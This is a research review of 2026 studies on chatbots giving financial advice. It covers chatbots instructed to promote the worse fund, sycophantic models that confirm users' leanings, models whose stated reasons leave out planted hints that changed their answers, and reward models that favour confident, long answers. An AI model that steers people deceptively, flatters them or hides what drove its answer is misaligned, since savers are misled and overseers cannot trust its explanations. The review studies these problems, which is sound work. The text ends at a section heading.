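### Investors who did well without advice

Greubel and colleagues also divided investors by how much they put into the fund.

| | Invested up to 66 units (fund A better) | Invested 67 units or more (fund B better) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 28.1% | 87.7% |
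| Chatbot promoted the better fund | 74.4% | 95.0% |
| Chatbot promoted the worse fund | 15.8% | 48.4% |

The larger investors did very well without advice, but fewer than half of them chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the other one. When human advisers without financial training tried to mislead them, 70.5% still chose correctly. Fewer than half of the smaller investors chose correctly on their own, but good advice helped them greatly. With the bank's chatbot, their share of correct choices rose even further, to 85.6%.

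The participants who invested more also scored higher on a test of financial literacy. According to *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), the University of Bayreuth's press release about the experiment, AI can therefore talk financially capable people out of decisions they would have got right.

A less alarming explanation also fits the figures, since many people in both groups may simply have picked the fund with the lower management fee. Without advice, 88% of the larger investors chose fund B, but so did 72% of the smaller ones, for whom it was the wrong choice. Greubel and colleagues raise this possibility and point out that the fee resembles the annual charge on real funds. Choosing the lower fee is right for anyone who invests a lot, so some of the larger investors may have been right without knowing why. A chatbot that drew their attention to the commission could easily have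 changed their minds.

That would differ from talking someone out of a decision she understands. The experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because its chatbot talked many students out of correct answers they had felt sure of. Knowledge may still offer some protection, since exploratory analyses in the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to influence.

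Unlike the students, the investors in Greubel and colleagues' study did not choose a fund before seeing the advice. The results therefore show how many more people chose wrongly because of the chatbot, but not which individuals would have chosen correctly without it.

### How often the chatbot has to be right

These percentages make it possible to estimate how reliable a chatbot must be before investors are better off with it than without it. Suppose it promotes the better fund in a share q of conversations and the worse fund in the rest. It breaks even when

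q × 87.2 + (1 − q) × 34.4 = 63.7

which gives q = 29.3 / 52.8, or about 0.555. In this task, then, a chatbot helps on average if it promotes the better fund more than about 55% of the time. The bar is this low because more than a third of investors chose the worse fund when left alone.

By the same calculation, the chatbot needs to be right only about 21% of the time for the smaller investors, because they were usually wrong without it, but about 84% of the time for the larger investors. The better people's own judgment is, the more reliable a chatbot has to be to improve on it.

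GPT-5 mini easily meets all three thresholds when no one tells it which fund to promote. If an honest version were equally persuasive and right 99% of the time, nearly 87% of investors would choose the better fund.

The estimate assumes that people would respond to an honest mistake as they responded to deliberate steering. They might not, since an honest chatbot could express doubt when it was unsure, or give the figures that would reveal its error. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally costly. If each mistake the chatbot caused cost three times as much as each one it prevented, the chatbot would have to be right about 79% of the time.

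The 55% figure also can't be applied to other financial decisions. The pension saver's break-even point would depend on how often people in her position make the right choice without help and how readily they follow the chatbot, neither of which this experiment measured.

### Short answers were enough

Greubel and colleagues' results undermine the part of the claim that attributes the danger to long dialogues. The researchers told the chatbot to answer in no more than three short sentences and to avoid jargon and formulas. Investors most often sent one message, and few sent more than three. A few sentences were therefore enough to raise the share of investors who chose the worse fund from 36% to 66%.

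No one in the experiment received longer answers, so extra length might still have made the chatbot more persuasive. But savers can't rely on short conversations to protect them.

The chatbot gave reasons, though they were brief. In 91% of its conversations, it used the fees as an argument for the fund it was promoting. Such an argument can be true and still mislead. For example, a chatbot promoting fund A to someone investing 100 units can truthfully say that fund A takes only 2 units from each purchase, while fund B takes 6. The investor would still end up with less money in fund A, because fund A's 9% management fee outweighs the saving.

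Whenever the chatbot recommended a fund, it was free to explain why, so the experiment can't show how much the reasons mattered. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared recommendations with and without explanations, although in a task with no single right answer. In that study, 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw either a risky or a cautious portfolio recommended by AI and could revise their own. Half also saw a short explanation of the recommendation.

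The recommendations clearly influenced people. Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and most of those moved about halfway towards the AI's suggestion. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the risky and the cautious recommendation showed up in the final portfolios. But the explanation had no detectable effect on people's final portfolios or on how closely they followed the AI.

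This seems to conflict with the finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations made people more likely to adopt an AI's answer. One possible reason is that the Korean employees had more information. They could see the past returns and risk of every product, and could infer much of the reasoning from the recommended percentages. Choi and colleagues also tested only one short paragraph for each portfolio, written by models from 2024, and a better argument might have had more effect.

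### Why the chatbot was more persuasive than people

Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for what might explain the chatbot's advantage over the human advisers. The number of messages can't explain it, because investors sent about as many to people as to chatbots. The chatbots' answers tended to be longer, despite a three-sentence limit, but longer advice was not clearly more successful.

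Human advisers mentioned fees less often than the chatbots did, in 81% of conversations, and used a wider mix of other arguments. Untrained advisers brought up returns or performance in 47 of their 600 conversations, although two funds that track the same index can't differ in that respect. Neither these differences nor measures of tone and readability explained the chatbots' greater success.

The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate each adviser's persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. The chatbots had been 12.2 percentage points more successful than the humans at getting investors to choose the promoted fund. Among conversations with the same rating, the difference shrank to 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers also accounted for language style, the difference was 6.3 points.

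This is weak evidence about the cause. GPT-5 mini had written the chatbots' advice, so it may have rated its own style more highly, although Claude Haiku 4.5 gave broadly similar results. The ratings also don't show whether the advice was persuasive because of clearer wording, as the illusion of clarity would predict, or because of better-chosen arguments. Investors also knew whether their adviser was a person or a machine, and some may have assumed that a machine would be better at sums. That assumption would have been correct here, since the machine gave bad advice only because it was instructed to.

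### Whether misled investors felt sure

Some investors may have followed the chatbot only because they had to pick a fund and didn't know which was better. To show that the advice created an illusion of clarity, researchers would have to find that misled investors were confident as well as wrong.

Greubel and colleagues asked investors how confident they were that they had chosen the better fund. But the paper does not break down the answers by which fund the chatbot promoted, so it doesn't show whether misled investors were as confident as the others.

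The nearest figures are in the appendix, which gives each group's average "decision satisfaction" on a scale from 1 to 5. It was 3.49 without advice, 3.57 with either chatbot and 3.33 with an untrained human adviser. Decision satisfaction may be the confidence question under another name, but the paper doesn't make that clear. Investors with a chatbot were about as satisfied as those who decided alone. They were also about as accurate, with about 63% choosing the better fund when well-advised and misled investors are counted together. There could be a large difference in satisfaction between those two groups that the averages don't show, or there could be none.

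Investors also rated the neutral chatbot's advice, giving it an average of 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, a statistically significant difference. Greubel and colleagues suggest that banks could check what their chatbots are recommending when ratings are unusually low.

But the lower average satisfaction may have come from investors who rejected the bad advice, rather than from misled investors who sensed something was wrong. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 34% of investors rejected its recommendation, compared with 13% when it promoted the better one, and people who reject advice are probably less satisfied with it. If they rated it about 1.5 points lower than people who followed it, that alone would produce the whole difference, and investors who took the bad advice would have been just as satisfied as those who took the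 good advice.

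## Investment experiments on chatbots that confirm or correct a belief

Greubel and colleagues told their chatbot which fund to promote. Most people who ask a chatbot about money face a different risk, that it will agree with an answer they already favour. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The chatbot in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment was similarly agreeable.

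### Users who get the answer they want

Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *The double-edged mind*, gave 374 people an investment decision with real payoffs. LeCompte, in *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, describes the experiment's two stages. Participants first saw only the investments' names and chose between cash, a standard exchange-traded fund (one bought and sold like a share) and a matching fund of companies selected on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. They then reconsidered with a chatbot (Gemini 2.0 Flash, unlabelled), with a search engine or without help.

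People with the chatbot were more likely to buy a fund, and to stay invested, than those in either other group. They also seemed to find investing less difficult and to feel more confident in their choices. The chatbot may have helped them, because people who keep all their long-term savings in cash usually give up a lot of growth. But neither fund was a dominated choice, so the experiment can't show whether the extra confidence was justified, and people can find investing less difficult without understanding it better.

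More worryingly, participants used the chatbot to confirm and strengthen beliefs that the researchers had induced in them, although the chatbot had no bias towards those beliefs. Damm and colleagues conclude that users can prompt even an unbiased model to validate what they want to believe.

This could happen even if the chatbot says nothing false. In an invented example, one investor hopes ESG funds are the better investment and asks a chatbot why they do well, while another hopes the opposite and asks why they lag. The chatbot gives each of them some true reasons. A search engine also responds to leading questions, but it returns pages by several authors, some of whom may disagree with the investor, whereas a chatbot writes one answer to the question asked.

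Chatbots and search engines may be equally good for finding facts. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people who researched issues of concern to British voters learned as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. The choice of tool may matter mainly when people hope for a particular answer.

### An agreeable chatbot that moved people the other way

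Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether an agreeable chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Each of 1,510 US adults faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as splitting money between a savings account and a share fund, working out a tax bill or giving money to a stranger. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then made some final choices straight away and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

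One version of the chatbot imitated an ordinary consumer product. The other had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Both were sycophantic. On average, 62% of the points the ordinary version raised in a conversation supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the other version. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that the ordinary version was about as sycophantic as most.

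The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. In a separate survey, 82% of 249 researchers predicted that the gap would widen, as it should have if the chatbots had simply reinforced people's leanings. The table shows the effects of both versions of the chatbot compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

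| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Gap between their beliefs about which direction was right | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, on tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Certainty about the final choice, on tasks with a right answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, on other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

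Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the more sycophantic version moved both choices and beliefs about 0.17 standard deviations towards people's first inclinations. This cancelled most of the ordinary chatbot's moderating effect on choices, so people who talked to the more sycophantic version chose much as they would have with no chatbot. But they ended up more confident that their first inclination had been right.

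People who used the ordinary chatbot became both more certain and more accurate, which is evidence against the claim that conversation raises confidence without improving accuracy. The more sycophantic version fits the claim better, because it raised certainty at least as much, but its small effect on errors could be due to chance. However, a simpler analysis of the same data put the two versions' effects on errors much closer together (0.12 and 0.10). The averages also combine people who ended up right with people who ended up wrong, so they don't show the certainty of those who were wrong.

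Five of the 30 tasks were financial. In these, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.15 standard deviations, about as much as in the other tasks, but the evidence was weaker (significant only at the 10% level).

### Why agreement did not push people further

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have usually overlooked more reasons against the choice they lean toward than reasons for it. If so, a chatbot that mostly agrees with them can still change their minds with the one objection it raises. Their explanation fits Koriat and colleagues' finding that writing down a supporting reason hardly changed people's confidence.

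One participant, who had $1,000 to divide between savings and a share fund, leaned towards savings. The chatbot agreed that savings could bring peace of mind, asked how a 15% fall in the fund would feel, and suggested keeping 80% in savings. The participant put $200 in the fund. The chatbot never disagreed, but it turned a vague preference into a definite split that included shares.

The more sycophantic version praised another participant's willingness to take risks. When the participant asked how to improve the odds, it suggested adding other investments and reviewing the portfolio regularly. The participant had to point out that the task allowed neither.

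Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. The difference is tiny, but it gives developers no reason to think that users want more flattery.

These results may not extend to longer conversations or firmer beliefs. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researcher Dana Calacci says that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. Most participants had also only just formed their leanings. Someone who has defended a losing share to her family for three years has more at stake and may welcome agreement more. Cheng and colleagues found that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in personal conflicts, where they also have pride to protect. But that experiment compared sycophantic chatbots with less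 sycophantic ones, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

### Arguing people out of a misconception

Chatbots can also correct beliefs people already hold. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people rate their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions from −100 to 100, without revealing that they were misconceptions. One was that stocks of better-run companies are always better to buy. Each participant explained why they believed the statement they had rated highest. A GPT-4o chatbot then argued against it, using the participant's reasoning and an explanation from finance professors.

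In the first study, 239 people also discussed a neutral opinion that they held strongly, such as that cats are better pets than dogs. Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement. The comparison matters because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them a second time. When a further analysis adjusted for the initial strength of each belief, the difference was about 18 points, which was only just statistically significant.

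On average, people ended up near zero, so the chatbot left them unsure rather than convinced of the opposite. The correction still held ten days later among the 114 people who came back. Ross and colleagues did not follow them for longer or look at what they did with their money.

### Discussing a misconception without challenging it

The second study tested whether the chatbot has to argue against the belief. Its 721 participants either talked to the persuasive chatbot, got a response from a neutral one, wrote down their own reasons for the belief, or did an unrelated task.

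| | Average change in belief, compared with the unrelated task | Moved at least 5 points further towards the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 11% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | +1 | 20% |
| Neutral chatbot | +2 | 28% |
| Persuasive chatbot | −49 | 8% |

The persuasive chatbot produced a large correction, while the neutral one led more people to strengthen their existing belief. Ross and colleagues suggest that discussing a belief without challenging it may imply that it is reasonable. They warn that financial chatbots not designed to correct misconceptions could make them worse.

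But the neutral chatbot hardly changed the average belief. Some people became more convinced of the misconception, so others must have become less convinced. The chatbot seems to have moved people's opinions further apart.

The neutral chatbot also differed from an ordinary one because it was instructed to understand the user's belief, stay neutral and avoid changing anyone's mind, which ruled out correcting a mistake. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested had no such instructions, and it made people more accurate. GPT-4o was also unreliable at assessing these misconceptions. When the researchers asked it to rate the same statement several times, it sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed.

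The length of the conversation may have contributed to the 49-point correction along with the instruction, because only the persuasive chatbot's conversations lasted several turns. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of that chatbot's users for sending fewer than three relevant messages. People who engage that little are probably harder to persuade, so the average correction across all users may be smaller.

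### Arguments pitched too low or too high

The third study varied how sophisticated the chatbot's arguments were. Participants placed themselves in one of seven bands of financial knowledge, and the persuasive chatbot argued at the level of either their own band or one at least three bands higher or lower.

Belief in the misconception fell by 54 points after matched arguments, but by only 26 after arguments pitched too low. People found the simpler arguments less convincing and thought the chatbot that used them was less competent. Arguments pitched too high lowered belief by 67 points, which was not reliably different from the drop after matched arguments.

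Differences between the people, rather than the arguments, may explain part of this pattern. With seven bands and a gap of at least three, arguments pitched too low could only go to people who rated their knowledge as average or better, and arguments pitched too high only to people who rated it as average or worse. In the first study, less knowledgeable people changed their beliefs more.

The chatbot version that made overly complex arguments corrected participants at least as well as arguments at their own level. The researchers told it to use graduate-level finance, including asset-pricing models and the mathematics of options, and to make the mismatch with participants' knowledge jarring. Many participants can't have followed much of what it said, which casts doubt on the idea that people are persuaded because they understand. If they changed their minds because the chatbot sounded like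 an expert, it could probably have talked them into a misconception in the same way.

### What decided the direction

The same techniques can lead people towards the truth or away from it. The persuasive chatbot in the study by Ross and colleagues gave reasons, answered objections and tailored its case to the user. The chatbots that Jones and colleagues told to defend wrong answers also gave reasons and answered objections, and they talked many students out of correct answers. In both studies, and in the one by Greubel and colleagues, the researchers' instructions determined which way the chatbots steered users, who saw the arguments but not the instructions.

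The chatbot in *The Double-Edged Mind* had no assigned side to argue for, so what it confirmed depended on the users' own questions. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot had no assigned side either, and it had each user's leaning from the first message. Yet by default it mixed agreement with objections, which moved people's views back towards the middle.

These two results may differ because the users asked for different things. Conlon and Schwardmann supplied a ready-made opening message that described the decision and stated the leaning, and only 14% of users edited it. A chatbot is free to raise a drawback when a user mentions that she is leaning towards a fund, but if she asks for five reasons to buy it, a helpful chatbot will probably provide them.

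Instructing a chatbot to correct the user works only if someone knows in advance which belief is wrong. Ross and colleagues had a list of ten misconceptions and an expert's answer to each. The pension saver's mistake would not have been on such a list, because her belief about the allowance is true for most people.

None of these experiments shows which influence is stronger when people use chatbots for their own investments. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, found that investors who adopted an AI assistant shifted from individual shares towards index funds. This runs against the possibility, which Baldinger also considered, that sycophantic answers merely affirm what investors already do.

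## Tests of the models: how often the advice is wrong and whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The harm done by extra confidence in a chatbot's financial advice depends on how often the advice is wrong, and recent audits report widely different error rates.

### Good general advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) reached one of the more favourable conclusions. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts each: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They sent the prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice every year of their adult lives.

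The simulated people did better than most real ones by the standards of life-cycle theory, the economics of spreading spending and risk over a lifetime. Almost all had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. About 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than that, according to Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*. Nearly all the simulated people owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and held a smaller proportion in shares after 45. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. Only 6% of the people who wrote the prompts mentioned emergency savings or other ready cash, but 83% of the replies did.

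The advice had weaknesses too. It relied on rules of thumb and led people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply even when they had savings. Its quality also depended on the prompts. People described their finances in 43 words on average, and only about a third gave an amount in dollars. Prompts by men, by people with higher financial literacy and by people who had used AI for financial guidance before led to 4–6% more wealth at age 60. About two-thirds of the difference between men and women in recommended holdings of share funds came from what they wrote. The rest arose because GPT-5.2 recommended larger holdings when the researchers labelled the same prompt as a man's.

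This method tests single replies of up to 200 words, not conversations, and it needs a second model to turn each reply into exact amounts. In one example, a reply advised a 22-year-old to start with $1,000 of emergency savings, build up to three to six months of expenses, and pay off expensive debt before investing. The second model converted this into $1,000 in bonds and $5,633 in shares, but a real 22-year-old might well have taken it as a reason to hold off on shares.

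### The study that found 57% of answers wrong

The widely reported finding that AI models get financial questions wrong 57% of the time comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). The firm tested 18 models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It asked each model 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, student loans, mortgages and inheritance tax, and repeated each question five times in total. The main figures exclude one model that its developer had since retired.

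| | Wrong or incomplete answers |
|---|---|
| All questions, average of 17 models | 57% |
| Easiest questions (no calculation) | 46% |
| Hardest questions (several tax rules and exact figures) | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5 with reasoning) | 39% |
| Best model, hardest questions | 67% |

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that an answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Omissions accounted for 55% of failures (18% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37% were incomplete in other ways). If each failed answer is counted once, about 32% of all answers failed because something was missing and about 25% failed for other reasons. Invented rules made up 6% of failures, or between 3% and 4% of all answers.

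An incomplete answer can reasonably be called wrong, since the pension saver's whole problem was an omission. Other errors were plainer. One model misstated a pension tax rule in a way that could have led to a £17,500 tax bill, and another answer included a made-up rule that people who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese report by 金融界 on the Financial Times's coverage, gives both examples and adds that newer models generally did better than older ones.

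Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that consumers can't rely on general chatbots. It also chose the questions and the pass mark, which is a reason to treat 57% as the result of one demanding exam. The errors are easy to check against the rules, though.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree mostly because they count different things as good advice. Choukhmane and colleagues would probably have approved of the pension saver's advice because it encouraged her to save more for retirement. Saturn would have failed it if the marking scheme required a warning about the lower allowance, and either judgment would be reasonable.

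Auditors can rate the same recommendation differently. Researchers at the University of Georgia asked seven chatbots how much of their savings a retired couple should withdraw each year, and all seven said 4%. Peat (2026), in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, reports this as sound advice in line with traditional financial planning, but Choukhmane and colleagues count fixed withdrawal rules as a flaw because people who follow them tend to spend too little in retirement.

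Accuracy also varies by subject. In the personal finance test in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 often had near-perfect scores on core topics such as diversifying a portfolio. But on income tax planning, the six closed models in the test scored from 40% to 100%, and six open ones scored between 10% and 30%.

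So a saver who asks whether to build up an emergency fund or buy a diversified fund will probably get good advice, and her extra confidence will usually be justified. The risk is much higher when the answer depends on exact tax rules and on facts about her that she hasn't mentioned. Saturn's 43% pass rate can't be compared with the 55% at which Greubel and colleagues' chatbot would have broken even, because an incomplete answer can still leave someone better off than no answer.

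### Advice that depends on one answer

Advice can also be poor without an identifiable mistake if it ignores most of what the client said. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested for this by inventing 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, risk tolerance and other details varied independently. GPT-4o and three models from the GPT-5.4 family built each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. To measure how much each detail mattered, the researchers then trained a simpler statistical model to predict the portfolios from the clients' details.

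They measured how far the advice depended on a few details with a concentration score:

FC = Σ s_j²

Here s_j is detail j's share of the total predictive weight. If ten details mattered equally, the score would be 0.10. If risk tolerance had 80% of the weight and two other details had 10% each, the score would be 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. For the amount GPT-4o put into shares, the score was 0.78. In most of the models, risk tolerance had between 57% and 88% of the weight, while income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly.

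Risk tolerance should matter a great deal in financial advice, and there is no agreed correct weight for it. But a client's answer to a question about risk is not very reliable. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. There were four possible answers, and 41% of people chose a different one the second time. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven late-2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model saw every household twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with all other facts the same.

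Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers sent an identical prompt twice, the share moved by only 1 to 4 points. A saver who checked the advice by asking the same question again would get almost the same number and could easily mistake that for precision.

Some of the movement is justified, because people's attitudes do change, especially during a financial crisis. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much by treating each answer as part real attitude and part noise. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth predicted 21% of the variation in the answers. The proportion of a change that an adviser should act on is then

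λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times too strongly. The estimate treats every change of answer as noise and assumes the models show their full response to a client's attitude when told the answer is very reliable. If the answers were much more reliable than they seem, with a correlation of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5's reaction would be about right and the others' would be 1.3 to 1.5 times too strong.

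Warning the models that such answers are unreliable made their advice steadier, but it also led them to recommend 22% in stocks, instead of 4%, to people who had said they would take no risk. Asking a clarifying question worked far better. In a scripted test, changing each client's answer by one level moved the advice by 34 points. The difference shrank to 2 points when the client replied that the new answer was a slip, and the models still followed the change when the client said it was deliberate. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the improvement came from the information rather than the back-and-forth.

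### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Ross and Lo's results give some reason to doubt that the personal details in an AI's stated reasons, such as "because you are 58 and can leave the money invested", affected its recommendation. When GPT-5.4 Nano had to search the web first, its portfolios became less personal. The average overlap between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.33 to 0.42, on a scale where 1 means identical. Yet in 87% of cases, two other AI models judged the reasons it wrote after searching to be better tailored to the client than those it wrote without searching. Human readers might judge differently, but a bank that checked only the reasons would think the advice had become more personal when it had become less so.

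Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* if it reflects what actually determined the answer. They often test this by planting a hint:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
3. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

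A test of financial advice might add "my brother-in-law, who works at a bank, says bonds" to a question about pensions. If the recommendation changed to bonds but the stated reasons were all about interest rates, those reasons would omit the brother-in-law's influence.

Young (2026) recounts the history of the method in *Lie to Me*. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced it and found that such cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that included it.

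Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which acknowledged hints between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. But these figures cover the whole reasoning trace, which many users never open. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the trace with the visible answer in about 10,500 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55% of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. Both mentioned it in 32%, and neither did in 12%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model that acknowledged hints most often in its full reasoning, left them out of the visible answer in 92% of cases.

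How often the answers disclosed a hint depended on its type. When models went along with a professor's opinion, 59% of the answers openly acknowledged this. When the hint was that the model had given a certain answer before, this appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 72% of cases. In a long conversation, a chatbot that has told a saver to pay in her whole bonus might likewise repeat that advice partly because it gave it earlier, while presenting its reasons as if it had considered the question afresh.

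These percentages are rough. Young counted a hint as mentioned if the text contained certain keywords, such as "professor" or "previously", and a long trace is more likely to contain one than a short answer. Some of the models might also have chosen the hinted answer without the hint. A chatbot may also leave a hint out of a short answer because it leaves out most of its working.

### Evidence that explanations are informative

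Planted hints reveal the cases where explanations fail, but not how often they are useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model first answered a question, for example whether an employee with a certain age, salary and job was likely to leave, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer about a slightly different employee, both with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the proportion of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

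NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation cuts the error rate from 30% to 21%, and the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11% and 37%. The models' explanations of their own answers improved predictions more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones, so the self-explanations evidently contained some information about how each model decides.

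Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five models making predictions got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

The two lines of research are compatible. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation, but that models often keep producing reasoning after reaching an answer. If this carries over to financial questions, a worked tax calculation should show more reliably how a model reached its answer than a paragraph on why a fund suits someone's goals.

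Even faithful reasons would not have protected the pension saver, because her chatbot had no information about the earlier withdrawal. They would help her understand what the advice depends on, for instance whether it would change if she were ten years younger. To find out whether the advice is right, she has to compare it with the rules and her own circumstances.

### How training rewards long and assured answers

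A model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably write helpful answers. Developers have commonly trained chatbots further on people's preferences, which works roughly as follows:

1. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

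The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose people can't tell which of two tax answers is correct, and pick the longer one 60% of the time because it looks more thorough. To match their choices, the reward model has to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot can then raise its score by writing more, even though nobody decided to reward length. Even if people never favour padding, the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of completeness, because complete answers tend to be longer. It can also learn to reward confidence and agreement if people tend to prefer answers that sound certain or support their own opinions.

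*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) cites Singhal and colleagues (2024) among the evidence that reward models favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing substantive. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training models on human preferences made evaluators more likely to approve wrong answers.

Developers have since made progress on length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models on correct solutions to school maths problems, which they padded from about 170 words to about 480. An older model clearly favoured the padded versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, penalised wordiness so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

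The preference for confident answers has been more persistent. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to wrong answers, all five reward models gave the hedged versions lower scores, even though the hedge would warn readers that the answer might be wrong. Hedging a correct answer also made the models less likely to prefer it to a wrong one, reducing their accuracy by 22.6% on average. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid admitting doubt, which supports Steyvers and colleagues' suggestion that preference training is one reason explanations convey so little uncertainty. These results show how the problem can arise, but commercial chatbots may use different reward models, so the results don't measure how severe it is in ChatGPT or Claude.

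Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's length and hedging biases by finding the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to each one and removing it from the model's calculations. This did not work well for sycophancy, which has no single such pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can strengthen others. For example, a developer who penalises length might end up with a chatbot that writes shorter answers but flatters its users more.

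Replacing people's preferences with a checklist doesn't remove the incentive to write more either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of training with checklists in which 90% of the marks were for things an answer had to include. Longer answers met more of those requirements but were no better at leaving out what they were supposed to. Saturn's marking scheme also listed items that answers had to include, so a developer who trained a chatbot to pass it would probably get longer answers.

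Some of that length would be useful. Researchers at the Open Data Institute (ODI) tested chatbots on questions about British government services and found that forcing them to be concise made their answers less accurate. A reward model that simply penalised length would give the pension saver's chatbot a lower score whether it added a sentence about earlier withdrawals or a sentence of padding.

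## Evidence from actual investors: trades, surveys and ratings of advice

Audits can't show what people do with a chatbot's answers, because that requires records of both the conversations and the trades that followed. Baldinger obtained both from Mezzi, a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She had worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor but has no financial interest in it.

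The data cover investors' linked brokerage and retirement accounts, so Baldinger could see what an investor asked, what the assistant answered, and what the investor then bought and sold. Gupta (2026) reports in *Your Portfolio on AI* that the data contain 70,000 pairs of prompts and answers, and gives many more details of the results. Gupta chaired Baldinger's doctoral committee, so this account is not an independent check on the results.

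### What investors bought after they started asking

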